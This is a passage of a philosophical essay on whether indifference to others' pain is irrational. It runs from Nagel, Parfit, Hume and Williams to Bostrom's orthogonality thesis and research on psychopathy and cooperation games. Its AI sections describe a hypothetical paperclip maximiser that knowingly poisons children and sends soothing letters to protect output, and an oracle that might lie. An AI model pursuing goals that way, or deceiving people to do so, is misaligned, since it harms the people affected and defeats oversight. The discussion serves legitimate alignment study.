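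Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective reasons do not explain anything that happens, so we have no cause to believe in them. Ruth's pity for Martin explains why she drove him to the dentist, and we need not add that his pain really gave her a reason to. Nagel replied that a claim about reasons is a claim about what people should do or want, and that Mackie begs the question if he assumes that only what explains events is real. Mackie's test would also rule out Ruth's reason to look after her own tooth, which few egoists would welcome. But Nagel's reply shows only that Mackie has not ruled out either kind of reason. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examined several attempts to show that a reason to end one person's pain is a reason for everyone. He called egoism "wickedly hard to refute" and thought that only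 the argument from introspection had some force.

### Korsgaard and the reasons people share

Korsgaard thinks that Nagel's argument can be read in two ways. On one reading, which she calls objective realism, the badness of a toothache is simply there for anyone to recognize. She prefers intersubjectivism, on which values would not exist without rational agents, and people create shared values by adopting one another's ends. On this view, Martin's toothache is bad for Ruth because it is bad for Martin, and because of how she and Martin relate to each other.

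She gave her fullest argument that people can't keep their reasons private in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). There she borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that nobody could have a language that only he could understand, because nothing would then distinguish his using a word correctly from his merely thinking that he had. Korsgaard holds that reasons, like meanings, are public. In Ruth's case the argument runs roughly as follows:

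1. To act for a reason is to follow a standard that one can get right or wrong, and such a standard can't be private to one mind.
2. People therefore exchange reasons as they exchange words. If Ruth says she can't come to dinner because she has toothache, Martin takes this as counting in favour of letting her off.
3. When Martin asks for a lift because his tooth is about to become agonising, Ruth can't hear his words as mere noise. She hears them as giving her a reason.
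4. If she asks herself how she would like it if he ignored *her* toothache, she will see that she expects him to treat her pain as a reason, and that she has to do the same for him.

The step from Ruth's tooth to Martin's depends on the word "public". Ruth can understand Martin's reason and recognise it as a good one, but it doesn't follow that it is a reason for her to do anything. Defenders of egoism have long used chess to illustrate the difference. Ruth may see that her opponent has an excellent reason to move his bishop. His reason is public in the sense that anyone can grasp it, but it gives her no reason to help him.

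Korsgaard can answer that chess is a special case, because the players have agreed to compete. When people decide something together, such as when to meet, each treats the others' difficulties as difficulties for the plan. In her 1993 essay she says that moral philosophers have wrongly concentrated on what one person does to or for another, when the basic moral situation is people doing something together. This describes Ruth and Martin well if they are ordinary neighbours. Ruth could hardly get through a week without offering Martin reasons and accepting some of his.

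But a swindler also asks for things, gives explanations and listens carefully to what other people say. He takes a widow's account of her troubles as useful information about what she will believe. Korsgaard could rightly say that he isn't really sharing reasons with her, but he can understand her and get her money without sharing them.

Her essay also raises a difficulty about scope. If values arise from relations between people, she asks, why must everyone share them? Friendships, marriages and local communities may each give rise to their own values. Ruth could then have a reason to help Martin but none to help a stranger with toothache in another country. In *The Sources of Normativity* Korsgaard tried to extend the argument to animals, on the ground that their cries are no more mere noise than human words are. Yet an intersubjectivist would reject Pearce's way of comparing Jane's interests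 with the cow's. Korsgaard's intersubjectivist denies that goods can be added up across different people, because my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the sum is not good for anyone. If ten people had toothache, each person's pain would matter to Ruth, but the pains would not add up to one large evil for her to minimise.

### Parfit's Tuesdays

Parfit attacked the assumption that a person's final preferences are beyond criticism. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares in the normal way about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a man-made calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much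 as anyone would.

If it is Monday when Ruth hears about her tooth, and she shares this man's indifference, she will stay at home. She has made no mistake about the facts, and nothing in her present desires tells her to go. Parfit argued from such cases in three steps:

1. If all reasons came from an agent's own desires, someone who was well informed and consistent, and who did not care about future Tuesdays, would have no reason to avoid agony on one.
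2. But he plainly does have a reason to avoid it.
3. So some reasons do not come from desires, and a preference can be irrational in itself.

Parfit's example, if it works, shows that a final preference can be irrational, which would defeat Jane's defence that her stopping place is as good as Jill's. To extend the argument to Martin's tooth, one has to add that "it will be his" is as arbitrary a ground for indifference as "it will be on a Tuesday". Sidgwick would have disagreed, because he thought the distinction between persons was real and fundamental, and nobody thinks that about the distinction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Parfit's Tuesday example doesn't support the added claim, though his theory of personal identity might.

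Sharon Street, a philosopher who holds that people's reasons depend on what they themselves value, has questioned the example. Richard Chappell summarises her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street thinks the man seems irrational only because Parfit describes him so briefly, and she fills in the details in two ways.

In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the painful operation, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. His preference on Monday might then be closer to cruelty than to craziness, with the man on Monday making someone else suffer for his own benefit.

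In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Perhaps he belongs to a species that evolved so that once a week its members feel a calm detachment from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals. He will book his operation for a Tuesday, and he won't regret it when the day comes. His preference is very odd, but once these details are filled in, it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

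Chappell replies that Street has changed the case. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding his pain. So his Tuesday pains feel different from his other pains, and he has an ordinary reason for preferring them. Chappell suggests a stricter test, in which a machine can give Indy any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when the machine will also convince him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts the worse agony only because it falls on a Tuesday, and Chappell thinks that he is then as irrational as Parfit said.

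The test removes the calm that made Indy seem sensible, but it does not settle whether he is mistaken. He will want the pain to stop while he is in the machine, so he may again seem to be at odds with himself. He could reply in advance that this desire will rest on a false belief about what day it is, and that he stands by his choice. If he is that consistent, Street can still say that he is strange and that his preference breaks no standard he accepts. Chappell's final appeal is to intuition, and a defender of objective reasons will say that this is not a weakness. Nagel would add that we can reject a preference without finding a contradiction in it. The two sides then disagree about whether there are standards for preferences that hold whatever a person values, and the example can't settle that.

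Parfit's example seems so powerful partly because the man will suffer from his own indifference when a Tuesday comes and he is on the operating table. Ruth will never feel Martin's toothache, so she will never have cause to regret her choice in the way that Parfit's man does. People who are certain that he is irrational can therefore be much less certain about her, even if they accept that a pain can give someone a reason she does not want.

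### Criticism and ability

If Nagel is nonetheless right that Martin's pain gives Ruth a reason to help him, then she is open to a criticism that she can't answer by saying she doesn't care. It wouldn't follow that she is bad at anything else. Nagel assumes in the Tanner lecture that people's reasons may differ from what actually motivates them, even when they know all the facts. So on his view, Ruth could know everything relevant about Martin's tooth and still not help him.

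Some failures of reason make a person less able to get things done. A builder who can't multiply will order the wrong amount of timber, and a man who ignores how he will feel on Tuesdays will suffer every Tuesday. Ruth's failure need not harm her in this way. She can still predict when Martin's pain will start and how much he would pay for a lift, and use both facts to her advantage.

The same gap appears when the agent is a machine. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* describes the Kantian view that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge as they learn more. It also allows that a machine might be extremely efficient at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in this demanding sense. A Kantian could fairly call such a machine defective, but it might still be able to outwit people.

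Moral internalists hold that if Ruth sincerely judged that she ought to drive Martin, she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it. She has not made that judgment, and she can plan her afternoon perfectly well without it.

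## The case that indifference is only a difference in goals

Ruth leaves Martin at home, and her afternoon goes as she planned. On David Hume's account of reason, nothing has gone wrong in her thinking. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

Hume said that we use reasoning to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to work out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market and needs to know how much money that will take. If he wanted nothing, knowing the total would not move him to do anything. In the same way, Ruth can work out that giving Martin a lift to the dentist would spare him a night of agony, but this will move her only if she already cares about the lift or the agony. Hume thought that learning how causes lead to effects could not make anyone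 care about either the cause or the effect.

Hume also argued that a passion, such as desire or anger, can't contradict the facts because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. His anger, he wrote, no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He thought people can call a passion unreasonable in only two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, the mistake is in the belief. He concluded that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

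He then gave two examples that point the other way. He said it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what one knows to be one's own lesser good. So Hume was not defending selfishness. On his view, Ruth could skip her own appointment too without making an error, as long as she knew what would happen to her tooth.

Hume's claim that anger isn't about anything is hard to believe, since people are usually angry with someone about something, but he doesn't need it. A map that shows a nonexistent bridge is wrong, whereas an architect's drawing of a bridge isn't wrong just because nobody has built it yet. If desires are like the drawing, they can be about the world without being true or false. Nagel could reply that a drawing can still be bad, and that Hume has shown only that desires are never false.

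Hume also had an explanation of why Ruth's critics feel that reason is on their side. He thought some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Nagel thought it crazy to ask why another patient's pain should matter, and Hume could attribute this to Nagel's benevolence. That would explain how Nagel might be mistaken without showing that he is.

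### Williams and the limits of deliberation

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), developed Hume's idea into an account of what it means to have a reason. On what he called the internal interpretation, "Ruth has a reason to drive Martin" is true only if driving him would serve something in her existing motivations. These include her desires, loyalties, projects and habits of judging and reacting to people, and none of them has to be selfish.

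Williams thought that people can want to do something without having a reason to do it. He imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. The man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Williams also thought that people can discover reasons by deliberating, which includes using their imagination. If Ruth pictured Martin awake at three in the morning, holding his jaw, she might find that she did want to spare him. Williams saw no fixed boundary between this sort of reasoning and inspiration or conversion.

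His main example of someone whom deliberation will not reach comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him there. If his family still say that he has a reason to join, they must mean an external reason, one that holds whatever he cares about. Williams argued against such reasons roughly as follows:

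1. If something is a reason, then someone could act on it, and it would help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason can't explain an action by itself, because it is supposed to hold even while Owen is unmoved. He would have to come to believe in it, and in doing so acquire a new motive.
3. His family's stirring speeches might give him both the belief and the motive. But a defender of external reasons needs him to acquire them by deliberating correctly.
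4. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could take him from those to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it could not, he has no rational way to get there.

Williams concluded that calling someone irrational is "bluff" if we no longer claim anything about what he already cares about. He wrote, "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality." We can still call Ruth selfish, inconsiderate or cruel, and we may be right.

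Nagel would reject the fourth step. He could say that Ruth needs no prior motive, because she can recognise that agony is bad and be moved by recognising it. Williams thought Hume's opponents had to explain how this could happen. That is reasonable, but his argument then shows only that nobody has explained it well enough. An opponent may reply that nobody has adequately explained how we recognise that a proof is valid either.

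It is also hard to be sure that Ruth is beyond persuasion. When a man claims not to care about his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams observed that we may then be assuming that, at some level, he must want to be well. People have so many motives that this assumption is often right, but it would be much less reliable for a machine designed to have only one.

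### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's thesis covers machines of this kind, and it is narrower than Hume's claim or Williams's because it is not about reasons. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and every point on this graph stands for a possible agent.

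The thesis covers only "more or less any" level of intelligence and final goal, which allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's words "in principle" limit the thesis more. He says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and that it might still be hard to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, including one that respects human beings.

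Hume's separation of belief from motive would support the thesis. It would block the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent must arrive at certain moral beliefs and that these would then move it to act. But Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do. It could be somewhat moved by the thought that suffering is bad, and still make paperclips.
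- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be superb at engineering and strategy without ever coming to believe that suffering gives it a reason to act.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire. A theory about how beliefs motivate people would then not apply to it.

Bostrom and a moral realist are most likely to disagree about the second possibility, because a realist may think that an agent clever enough to outwit humanity would discover moral truths along the way. Bostrom only has to deny that it would necessarily do so. He takes no stand on whether an agent without such beliefs would be fully rational, or on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is. His argument requires only that such an agent could be very good at getting what it wants.

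### An agent that counts paperclips

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which predicts the outcomes of each action, counts the paperclips in them and picks the action with the highest expected count, shows how such an agent might work. crazy88 states the general rule, which is that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

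EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the score the agent gives that outcome. The sign Σ means that the products of these two numbers are added up over all possible outcomes. For the paperclip maximiser, U(o) is the number of paperclips in *o*.

Suppose that two agents, Clip and Mercy, are each deciding what to do with a paperclip factory on a river. Clip wants as many paperclips as possible, and Mercy wants as few people as possible to fall ill. They have exactly the same model of the world. They both know that pollution from the factory would mostly harm children who swim in the river, and they know how bad the stomach cramps would be.

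| Plan | What Clip and Mercy both predict | Expected paperclips | Expected number of people ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the waste | 90%: 10 million paperclips, nobody ill; 10%: the filter fails, 5 million paperclips, 50 people ill | 9.5 million | 5 |
| Dump the waste | 80%: 20 million paperclips, 400 people ill; 20%: inspectors close the factory early, 5 million paperclips, 100 people ill | 17 million | 340 |
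| Close the factory | Certain: no paperclips, nobody ill | 0 | 0 |

Clip dumps the waste, because 0.8 × 20 million + 0.2 × 5 million comes to 17 million paperclips, more than either of the other plans would give it. Mercy closes the factory. The two agree on every probability and on what would happen to every child, and differ only in which column they use to choose. A third agent might care about both paperclips and children, and count each illness as being as bad as losing 100,000 paperclips. It would install the filter, which scores 9 million on that scale, compared with 0 for closing the factory and minus 17 million for dumping the waste.

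Clip's model already includes the last column, so telling Clip about the children would not change its choice. It will take their illness into account if that affects production. If sick children brought the inspectors sooner, for example, Clip might install the filter after all and send the parents a kind letter to protect production.

Yudkowsky and others later set out the idea at length in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. They ask the reader to imagine aliens offering a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and they would still remember to eat in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without the payment. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted,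 inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because its task is no harder than working out how to make paperclips.

The entry also denies that the thesis implies moral relativism. When Clip dumps the waste, it is acting on a factual conclusion about which plan leads to the most paperclips, not on a view that children don't matter. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence for or against the claim that poisoning children is objectively wrong.

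In the LessWrong thread, Yudkowsky used this kind of design to challenge Pearce. Anyone who thinks that a fact about suffering must change how every intelligent agent behaves has to name the stage at which that fact determines what the agent does, however else the agent is built. Clip uses the fact that children will fall ill to predict the results of dumping the waste. When it counts paperclips, the illness matters only if it changes the count. It then compares the plans only by their totals. The children's suffering does not itself count against dumping the waste at any of these stages.

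In most people, distress is the stage between seeing a sick child and wanting to help. But that depends on how humans are made, and Yudkowsky's challenge is about any mind. Pearce could say that a model that fully represented the children's cramps would itself be in pain. He would then have to explain how that pain affects a decision rule based only on the number of paperclips.

Nagel does not have to meet the challenge, because he thinks people can have reasons that don't motivate them. He can say that Clip has a reason to spare the children and ignores it. Yudkowsky's argument counts against the prediction that intelligent agents will come to care about suffering, but not against the claim that they ought to.

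### How much of the dispute is about words

A critic may object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence guarantees his conclusion. If "intelligence" means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing how to reach a goal, then no final goal can be unintelligent. Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence is open to a similar objection, since it is benevolent partly by definition.

Bostrom chose his definition of intelligence because he wants to predict what different systems would do. Arbital makes the same point with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would enclose a star to capture its energy. A machine that could build one would be just as powerful even if philosophers refused to call it intelligent.

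Even with this definition, the thesis could have been false. An agent that wanted only paperclips might keep noticing how pointless they were, and have to avoid thinking too hard in order to keep wanting them. It would then plan worse than an agent with a better goal. According to Arbital, a handicap like this would refute the strong form, as would some special difficulty in keeping the goal. A commenter on Arbital nevertheless found it strange that the entry argued for the thesis without offering any plausible way it could be false.

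ArisKatsaris suspected that the thread was a quarrel about words. One way to test this is to drop "intelligent", "rational" and "understand" and ask each side what it expects to happen. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could predict people, make plans and outwit them while caring nothing for their pain. Pearce agrees, provided that the machine feels nothing, so here they disagree only about what to call it. But two other disagreements would remain whatever words the two sides chose. Pearce expects a machine that fully felt other beings' pain to stop hurting them, while nothing in Yudkowsky's design would make it stop. Nagel and Williams disagree about whether Martin's toothache gives an indifferent Ruth a reason to help.

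Stuart Armstrong, who published the longest defence of Bostrom's thesis, thinks the choice of words makes the opposing view look better than it is. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would carry out the same task. He borrows a question from an online commenter, who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

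The joke is good, but a superintelligence, unlike a chess program, would have plenty of information about hungry people. A Kantian would also deny that the two sentences mean the same thing, because he thinks a rational being is more than an efficient algorithm. Armstrong can fairly reply that the Kantian then has to show that whatever people build will be a rational being in this fuller sense.

### Armstrong's defence

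Clip's goal is stored separately, so an engineer could replace it with Mercy's. Real systems need not work like that. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks and humans do not have a clear, separate utility function, and tries to defend the thesis without assuming one.

He first admits that it is literally false. An agent that wants above all to be inefficient can't stay highly efficient for long, and an agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down. So he defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

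Armstrong then argues that anyone who denied this would have to believe there is a goal, which he calls G, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. A human society could then spend a million years trying to design such an agent, with enormous resources and every incentive to succeed, and still fail. A well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it either, because the society would itself be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

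Armstrong's example of the society is less convincing than he suggests. People might pursue G for a while under threat or for pay, but few goals could hold a society together for generations, and a society that pursued G only because of a threat would not have it as a final goal. Armstrong answers that a man with a gun to his head may work very hard at a task he cares nothing about, and is no less clever than before. A programmer could put the gunman and his captive into one program, in which a simple part checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there is none. The captive part would not have G as a final goal, at least at first, but if the whole system reliably and cleverly worked towards G, this would make little difference to its victims.

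He also argues from oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. Suppose engineers connected an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI could ask what each available action would lead to and then choose the one that served G best. Together they would make a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who thinks such a system is impossible must therefore think nobody could build an oracle.

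A critic could answer that an oracle clever enough to foresee the victims' suffering would care about it, and would refuse to answer or would lie. But this assumes that great skill in prediction brings concern, which is what the critic was supposed to show. Armstrong adds that every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. On the critic's view, only agents with certain goals could somehow have this general skill.

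These arguments are much stronger against the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent than against the claim that it probably would be. Armstrong says they make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he said he wanted to make philosophers who expect a clever AI to find the right morality argue for that view instead of treating it as the default.

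### Possible and likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that readers have drawn far more from the thesis than Bostrom and Armstrong showed. It distinguishes three claims:

- It is possible for a highly intelligent AI to have almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so advanced AI will almost certainly be unfriendly.

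The post argues that people defend the first claim and then proceed as if they had established one of the others. In a small online poll it reports, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what was possible in theory. Some respondents may have misread the questions, so the polls show little about how common the confusion is.

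The objection itself is sound. Almost any combination of height and weight is possible, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Intelligence and concern for others might be similarly related. The post points out that Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, and that a strong tendency towards certain goals could exist even if that view is false.

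Counting possible minds doesn't give a probability either. Arbital notes that there are 2^1,000,000 minds whose descriptions are a million bits long, so a claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This is a reason to doubt the claim that no possible mind could want only paperclips. But engineers don't pick minds at random. Most would prefer an AI that doesn't kill anyone, and the post suggests that this preference could outweigh even great theoretical difficulty in making AI safe.

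The post's claim that the thesis has almost no practical relevance is too strong. Showing that a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals doesn't show that one will, but it does give designers a reason not to rely on intelligence alone for safety. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they have to work at giving the system the goals they want.

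## The case that lacking empathy is an advantage

Bostrom and Armstrong claim only that an indifferent agent can be as intelligent as a caring one. Shminux's remark about "a cognitive advantage" suggests a stronger claim, that an agent may be better off without empathy.

Lacking empathy might help a person get what he wants, leave more descendants, or judge without bias. It could do any one of these without the others. A man who deserts one family after another may father many children he never wanted and die in prison, leaving more descendants without getting what he wants. A judge who feels nothing for either side may give fairer verdicts without gaining anything himself.

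### Getting what one wants

Suppose that two estate agents, Anna and Karl, are each selling a house with a cellar that floods. They are equally clever, and both want the commission. Anna could say that the cellar is dry, but she would keep picturing the buyers carrying wet furniture upstairs, so she tells the truth. Karl feels nothing for the buyers, so he lies or tells the truth, whichever serves him better. He seems able to do everything that Anna can do and also to lie, and it is hard to see how an extra option could make him worse off.

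It could if the buyers see through him. Say that an honest deal is worth 3 to each side, that cheating someone who trusts you is worth 5, and that being found out and refused is worth 1. If Karl is the only cheat in town and buyers detect him with probability q, he earns on average

5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

Anna earns 3, while Karl averages 5 − 4q by cheating, where q is the share of buyers who see through him. He therefore earns more than Anna only if q is below one half. He averages 4.2 if one buyer in five sees through him and 1.8 if four in five do.

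Gossip makes things harder for Karl. Suppose nobody sees through him in advance, but everyone hears afterwards what he did. He earns 5 from his first deal and 1 from each deal after that. He is level with Anna after two deals, but after ten he has 14 and she has 30. He would do better to keep moving to towns where nobody has heard about him.

Experiments give this some support. *Situational Affordances and Psychopathy*, a doctoral dissertation, varied how long people played together and found that this affected whether psychopathic traits helped them. The results fit the view that such traits are an advantage in brief relationships and a disadvantage in lasting ones. Some people with these traits also seem to consider how long a relationship will last when choosing their victims. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* describes a study in which students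 chatted before playing a single round of a game. Students with more of the callous, manipulative traits tended to cheat partners who had interrupted them often and had little in common with them, and whom they therefore had little reason to expect to deal with again.

### Stealing a neighbour's water

The standard test of whether cheating benefits the cheater is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

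Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, compared 24 male criminal psychopaths in German high-security psychiatric hospitals with 24 men from the general population. Noll, Endrass and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, repeated the experiment with 28 bank traders.

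Each man imagined a water shortage lasting 40 days. Every day he could collect only his own ration or steal his neighbour's as well. If neither stole, each got 5 litres. If only one stole, he got 8 litres and the other got none. If both stole, each got 1 litre. The neighbour was a computer program that stole only after the man had stolen twice in a row, and stopped as soon as the man stopped.

| Group | Stole at least once | Player's average total | Neighbour's average total |
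|---|---|---|---|
| Men from the general population | 2 of 24 | 200.2 litres | 199.2 litres |
| Psychopathic patients | 10 of 24 | 204.9 litres | 181.2 litres |
| Bank traders | 22 of 28 | 201.9 litres | 148.2 litres |

The psychopaths' odds of stealing at least once were almost eight times those of the ordinary men, though most of the psychopaths never stole. The original paper's title refers to "higher rewards", but the psychopaths got only about 2% more water. When Noll and colleagues compared all three groups, the differences in players' totals fell just short of statistical significance. The psychopaths gained less than 5 litres from their thefts, while their neighbours lost about 18.

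They could have done much better. The program let any single theft go unpunished, which real neighbours seldom do, so a man who stole every other day, and on both of the last two days, would have finished with 263 litres.

The traders stole far more and gained even less, although their overall scores on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits were no higher than the ordinary men's. They knew the earlier results and were playing for no reward, so perhaps they were just trying to beat the neighbour. A person can therefore be ruthless in a game like this without being especially psychopathic.

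A human opponent can retaliate in less predictable ways. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, paired 60 male students for 40 rounds of a game in which each point was worth one cent. About half had scored high on a psychopathy questionnaire and the rest had scored low. The high scorers earned more against low scorers than against each other. Overall, high scorers averaged 73.5 points and low scorers 74.0, while two players who always cooperated would have earned 100 each. High scorers did not defect more often than low scorers, contrary to what the researchers expected.

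Balbuena and colleagues then ran computer simulations in which strategies multiplied if they earned well and died out if they didn't. Players modelled on the high scorers drove out those modelled on the low scorers. But tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, drove out both. So the success of the psychopathic style depended on who else was playing. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), similarly found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperated less, but that whether they earned more money depended on the game.

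### Leaving more descendants

Lacking empathy could be an evolutionary advantage even for psychopaths who are unhappy, poor or in prison. Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, proposed that natural selection keeps a small number of cheats in the population because cheating increases reproductive success while it is rare. She used "sociopath" broadly, for people whom others call psychopaths or antisocial personalities.

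Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) illustrates it with bluegill sunfish. Some males grow large and care for their young, while smaller "sneakers" mate quickly and leave. Sneaking works only while there are enough parental males to exploit.

Mealey thought there were two routes to sociopathy. Primary sociopaths have an extreme form of an inherited disposition and lack social emotions such as guilt and love. She expected them to make up a small, steady share of every society. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker form of it and turn to cheating because of conditions in their early lives, so their numbers should vary between societies.

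Ene and colleagues say cheats should do worse as they become common because they meet one another more often and people spot them more easily. With Karl's numbers, the first effect is not enough to stop cheats from spreading. Suppose that an honest person gets 0 if a cheat fools him and 1 if he spots the cheat and refuses, and that two cheats who meet get 1 each. A cheat who meets another cheat then always gets 1, while an honest person who meets one gets 1 at best and often nothing. If only one person in five saw through a cheat, cheats would go on doing better than honest people until there was nobody left to exploit. Cheats stay rare only if people become warier as cheats spread, until q reaches about one half and cheats and honest people do equally well.

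The best evidence that psychopathy helps people reproduce probably concerns sex. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals, calls opportunistic, uncommitted mating the psychopath's greatest advantage and adds that many people find psychopaths alluring. Ene and colleagues mention other evidence that fits Mealey's account: only about 1–3% of people qualify as psychopaths, genes explain an estimated 40–60% of the variation in psychopathic traits, and people with these traits seem more genuine when they deceive.

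But Ene and colleagues also find serious weaknesses in this account. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so psychopaths are not a separate type like the sneaker fish. Biologists have documented cheating types in fish and insects, but have much less evidence of them in highly social animals. Many genes and experiences contribute to psychopathy, and people can change tactics when their circumstances change. The reviewed studies also suggest that psychopathic traits involve trade-offs between having children and staying alive, and between having many children and having children who do well.

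Later theories have kept the idea of an advantage but changed the mechanism. Some researchers treat psychopathy as a response to a harsh childhood, in which it makes sense to have children early because one may not live long. Others argue that psychopaths benefit from violence as well as deception. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* describes "cheater-hawks", who exploit trust when they can and use intimidation when they can't, though it also reports that studies disagree about whether psychopathic traits are adaptive. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argues that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well, so Mealey's account is possible but unconfirmed.

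Even if she is right, she has not shown that psychopathy is good for psychopaths. *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* discusses an influential definition of a mental disorder as a harmful failure of some mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Evidence that psychopathy once helped people to reproduce would be a reason not to call it a disorder in this sense, but it could still ruin the life of someone who has it.

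### Judging without bias

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling other people's pain makes us judge badly. He compared empathy to a spotlight, which lights one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel more for people who are near, attractive or like us, and we can't feel a hundred times as much for a hundred strangers as for one.

One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, who told volunteers about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. The volunteers could move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more. Those who had tried to imagine how Sheri felt were much more likely to move her up, at the expense of children they hadn't heard from.

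This is a good argument against letting affective empathy decide who gets help, but it isn't an argument for psychopathy. Bloom wants to keep compassion, meaning concern that doesn't depend on affective empathy. His ideal is closer to the torture victim's doctor than to the torturer. Someone with neither empathy nor concern would not have moved Sheri up the list, but would also have had no reason to care whether the list was fair.

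Emotion can also distort decisions about one's own interests. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down small offers, although even a little money is better than none. If psychopaths are less bothered by unfairness, they should accept more of these offers and earn more.

In *The positive side of psychopathy*, Osumi and Ohira (2010) tested 28 Japanese students, 12 of whom scored high on the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy. Each student received 30 offers to split 1,000 yen. Half the offers were equal, and the rest gave the student 300 yen or less. The high scorers accepted 43.8% of the unfair offers, and the low scorers accepted 25.0%. The low scorers also sweated more at unfair offers than at fair ones, a sign of emotional arousal. The high scorers did not, but this difference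 between the groups fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The high scorers still refused more than half of the unfair offers. The students took home a tenth of their winnings, so the extra offers the high scorers accepted were worth only about 60 yen to each of them. Osumi and Ohira suggest that such people are insensitive to unfairness. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) reports a later study in which people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to punish unfairness, especially when punishing it cost them something. The researchers instead attributed this more to self-interest than to a failure to notice the unfairness.

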